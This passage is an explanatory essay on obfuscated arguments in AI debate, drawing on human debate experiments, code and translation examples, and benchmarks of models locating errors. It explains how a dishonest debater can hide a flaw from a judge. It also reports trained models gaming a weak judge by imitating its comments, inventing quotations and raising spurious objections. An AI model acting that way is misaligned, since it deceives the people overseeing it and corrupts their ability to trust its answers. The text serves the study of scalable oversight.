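The claim that RSA-2048 has no factors meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth, because it openly relies on a search that nobody has done. The perpetual-motion machine usually fails the third. Energy is conserved in every part of the machine, so the physicist can compare the energy entering and leaving each part, much as the auditor would compare subtotals. The inventor's mistake is in the part that seems to produce energy.

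Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to persuade the judge to trust a sound argument.

### Physics questions

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems. They recruited judges online and accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They published three such arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

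Each argument is a tree of subquestions, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. A flaw is either a node where they don't imply it or a dishonest answer that is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to check every node, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained it.

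The honest arguments were also long and fragile. The partial honest trees drawn up for comparison already had about 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded. The honest argument about a problem with three icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author expected to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, and would have had to restructure that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

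The two sides hardly disagreed at the leaves of the honest trees, where the largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. The rules favoured the debater whose stated probability was closer to the judge's, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win. For example, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, a logarithmic scoring rule favours the honest debater only when the judge's probability is above 98.9%. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be that confident.

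These figures explain why the physics arguments meet the fourth requirement better than the RSA argument does. A complete honest tree would have more than 60 nodes. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent subclaims should be only 55% sure that all of them are true, so even a sound argument looks doubtful.

It is much less certain that they meet the third. A reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts and was told that they had not done so systematically. The same reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had doubted every component equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. Another physicist might have seen at once which branch was bad. Even if nobody did, an expert could go through every node of a tree with only a few dozen. The difficulty came from limited time and the judge's limited knowledge of physics, and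 involved no hardness assumption.

The reader also suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply called this the obvious next step, but an expert may only sense from experience that an approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

### A large change to a program

Suppose a programmer submits a change of 5,000 lines, and earlier changes had about one bug per 1,000 lines. If bugs are independent, the chance that this change has none is less than 1%. The honest debater can therefore be 99% sure, without reading the change, that the claim "this change contains no bug" is false. But if there are five bugs, a random sample of 100 lines includes at least one only about 10% of the time.

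This example roughly meets the first three requirements, but the judge can do the same calculation. Few honest programmers would claim that 5,000 new lines are free of bugs, only that the program does its job, which can be true despite a minor bug. Claims like this can have stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims change the conclusion only a little. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say such an argument would need enough tests that together they make it likely the program behaves as intended, even if no single test is convincing.

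Claims about security are harder to defend in this way. "Nobody can use this program to read other people's files" is false if a single mistake lets an attacker read them. Tests on typical inputs provide little evidence about it, because an attacker looks for inputs that no tester would try. Honest programmers make such claims, and some of the claims are true. For a large program with a long record of security flaws, an honest debater can be confident that another flaw exists without knowing where it is. Security claims therefore come closest to meeting all four requirements.

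A bug is much easier for the honest debater to find if a test has failed because of it. If the change consists of 64 small edits and the failure persists once it appears, binary search finds the faulty edit in six tests.

Feedback of this sort also helps AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in 2,518 agent runs. Agents working on software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task in 72%, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they got less useful feedback. Rahman and colleagues regard this contrast as tentative.

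### Translation learned from one language

Suppose an AI system learns a language only from texts written in that language, with no dictionary or translated passages, and then translates a sentence for a judge who doesn't know the language. The translation may be right, but the system's evidence for it is a pattern across millions of sentences. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from data, and debate is aimed at the first. They considered other methods more promising for the second, such as checking what a system has learned overall from its data instead of checking each answer separately.

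Translation easily meets the first requirement, since a fluent debater can tell immediately that the opponent's version is wrong. But they can usually also tell which word is wrong, so translation fails the third requirement. The error is also hard to spread out. If the dishonest debater claims that the word for "river" means "road", that meaning will soon fail to fit other passages, such as one about fish swimming in the river.

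The honest debater can collect many such passages, and the argument is stable because it doesn't depend on any single one. But the judge can't read any of them and relies on the debaters to translate them too. So debate may fail here because the honest debater knows exactly where the opponent's error is but can't prove it.

### The best answer so far

Irving suspects that a weak form of obfuscation is common. It can arise whenever the task is to find the best example of something, such as the shortest delivery route. The dishonest debater offers the shortest route found so far and claims that no shorter one exists. Both sides may know from experience that more searching would turn up a shorter route, but neither has found one yet.

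Another hour of computing usually settles such a dispute, but it would not settle one about RSA-2048.

This remedy works less well when the route is already close to the best possible one, because each improvement takes much longer to find than the one before. But the false claim is nearly true by then, so a customer whose route is ten metres too long loses very little. Factoring is different, because a number that almost divides RSA-2048 is useless.

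### How well language models find the first error

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much harder it is for language models to locate an error than to tell that there is one. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by three leading models to 80 recent mathematics competition problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. The tested models had to judge every step and, in a separate task, name the first wrong step or say that there was none. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

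*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones. For each proof, the model answered either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. Wang and colleagues scored whether the answer correctly classed the proof as valid or invalid, and separately whether it was exactly right.

| Source | Material | Model | Tells whether there is an error | Names the first error |
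|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | competition solutions | GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | competition solutions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | olympiad-style proofs | GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | olympiad-style proofs | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | university-level proofs | GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 75.0% |

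The figures from Pandit and colleagues average a model's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Part of the gap there may come from asking for the first error in a separate prompt, which Wang and colleagues avoid by scoring the same answer twice. GPT-5.4's two scores on the olympiad-style proofs differ by 16 percentage points because it correctly rejected 56 proofs but blamed the wrong step. A debater who did this could attack a sound step and lose. However, some of these rejections may have been luck, because a model gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it objects to a sound step.

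*AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in how well models judge the steps taken by tool-using agents. The strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time.

Mistakes are harder to locate in longer runs. Rahman and colleagues built a test from 1,423 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best of six leading models named the exact step in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs, which averaged about 30 steps and could have up to 200. On science tasks, which averaged ten steps, the best score was 63.2%. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method that traces failures through the dependencies between steps. The method found the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than those tested.

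Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. But on the long software and terminal runs, the models could hardly tell that anything was wrong, so the first requirement was missing too. Detection was measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that had failed with the share of failed runs that the judge flagged. The best score on the software tasks was 69.9%, but a judge who flagged every run would score 67.5%, since 306 of the 600 runs had failed. On the terminal tasks, the best score was 88.2%, and flagging every run would score 85.7%. Detection clearly worked on the science tasks, where the best score was 80.0% and flagging every run would score 54.3%.

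Errors in these runs are hard to find for reasons unrelated to cryptographic hardness. One reason is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3% of the time in software runs and 5% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, the error rates were 40% and 58%. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a related problem in written reasoning, where the first step that looks wrong may only reveal an earlier error.

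A failed run can also contain too many candidate errors. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counted an average of 7.62 errors in each failed run, only one of which was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. Early errors can be harder to find. The method in *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54% to 57% of decisive errors near the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. Everything after an early error rests on it, so there is no visible turning point.

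Finding the error in an obfuscated argument is hard for nearly the opposite reason, because there may be only one false leaf and checking the neighbouring leaves gives no evidence of it.

None of these tests could include an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, because someone has to find the error before it can go into the answer key. Rahman and colleagues' annotators worked independently and agreed well on where the first mistake was, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on such labels, located first mistakes better than much larger general-purpose models. The low scores therefore reflect a limit of current models that better training can raise. In a debate held today, though, an error that the honest debater fails to notice does as much damage as one that nobody could find.

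### Why realistic cases may be rare

The builder of an obfuscated argument needs a long series of relevant subclaims, each uncertain given everything above it. Barnes has since doubted that the informal recipe for finding them works for every claim. Cryptography provides these subclaims mechanically, because designers try to remove every pattern that could link the output to the input. Ordinary subjects are full of such links, and an honest debater who knows the subject can use them as clues, as with the energy balance of each part of a machine, the fish in the river and the failed test.

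Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, and expect its advantage over people to come mainly from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If they are right, debates will rarely depend on problems like factoring RSA-2048, and will more often resemble the translation example, in which the honest debater can see the error but struggles to prove it.

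Length is less of an obstacle for AI debaters than for people. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that both sides write out their whole argument in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote unsupported passages from each other's text. According to the reply, this would work, and debate would probably run much like this in practice. The method fails only for arguments too long to write out. An AI system can easily read an argument with 60 nodes, or even 60,000, so a dishonest debater would need a far larger one.

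Mathematicians have an even stronger protection when they can write a proof in Lean and have a computer check it. Careful reading can also work on ordinary proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI system that checks each step against exact definitions. The system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs in the test set, while models that read the proofs in the usual way repeatedly accepted some of them. The sample is small, but these were research-level arguments whose flaws ordinary checking had missed.

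Translating an informal argument into Lean may drop an assumption or reverse an implication, and Lean checks only the statement it receives. A strong automatic prover may also reach a conclusion by a different route, bypassing the faulty step in the original. Wang and colleagues therefore used Lean's results only when a separate check found that the formal statement matched the informal one. With this check, GPT-5.4 identified the first error, or correctly reported none, for 81.4% of the olympiad-style proofs. When they relaxed the check, the figure fell to 70.9%, slightly below the model's 72.3% without Lean.

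### Why they may be more common than they look

The main evidence on the other side comes from the debates between people, where obfuscation emerged naturally according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Barnes and Christiano themselves made the weaker claim that a dishonest debater "can frequently construct such situations". The participants included researchers who were looking for weaknesses in the rules, and the work doesn't show how often an AI system would produce such arguments in training.

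They also had a more general reason for concern. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on such knowledge, and that no small or error-tolerant argument supports those decisions. If so, an honest debater would have to offer a long, fragile argument, and a judge who rejected all such arguments would reject much of what experts know.

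The judge also cannot always rely on lies contradicting themselves. One commenter on their post observed that people's worldviews are nearly self-consistent, because believers explain away each contradiction with another belief. A dishonest debater could borrow a worldview that others have spent centuries refining.

Experiments in 2026 trained AI systems to debate but were poorly suited to revealing obfuscated arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic attacked it. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was right, and each role earned reward by persuading this judge.

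Debate helped in this setting. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text that imitated the judge's comments. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed high. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

The failures that Kenton and colleagues report are much cruder than obfuscation. The critic used capital letters and quibbled about the wording of problems. When the judge was especially weak, the critic also invented quotations. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, as they describe it, the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

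Obfuscated arguments had little chance to appear in this experiment. The judge could read the whole solution, and the critic answered it in at most 150 words, so the debate never followed one branch of an argument too large to read. Both roles also had easier ways to win. Barnes and Christiano noticed something similar in their free-form debates, where obfuscation was less obviously useful because a dishonest debater could already rely on ambiguity and distraction. They saw the problem most clearly after they changed the rules to block those tactics. An experiment where simple bluffing still works is therefore weak evidence that obfuscated arguments are rare, even if none appear in it.

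The word limit adds another difficulty. Kenton and colleagues needed it because a critic without one quickly learned to overwhelm the judge with long replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, acknowledge that the limit may also exclude substantive criticism, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth. This critic learned slowly, while one trained only to classify solutions became accurate. Here too, identifying a wrong solution was easier than convincing the judge that it was wrong.

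In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using long texts and questions with checkable answers. They describe their results as a case of misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The protocol's protection against obfuscation depends on training finding a good estimator, so incentives that fail in practice would weaken that protection even if the theorem is correct.

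One result from Lechner and colleagues suggests that even rare obfuscated arguments could matter, though they do not discuss such arguments. They study what happens when the judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In their model, debaters answer a series of questions and have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts alone.

For any number d, one can construct a set of possible judges for which cooperating debaters need make at most d mistakes if all the verdicts are right. If k verdicts are wrong, the debaters may make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause about a thousand wrong answers. A few successful obfuscated arguments could likewise do disproportionate damage by teaching the debaters the wrong standards. The result describes the worst case for specially constructed judges, so real training may be much less sensitive to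 wrong verdicts.
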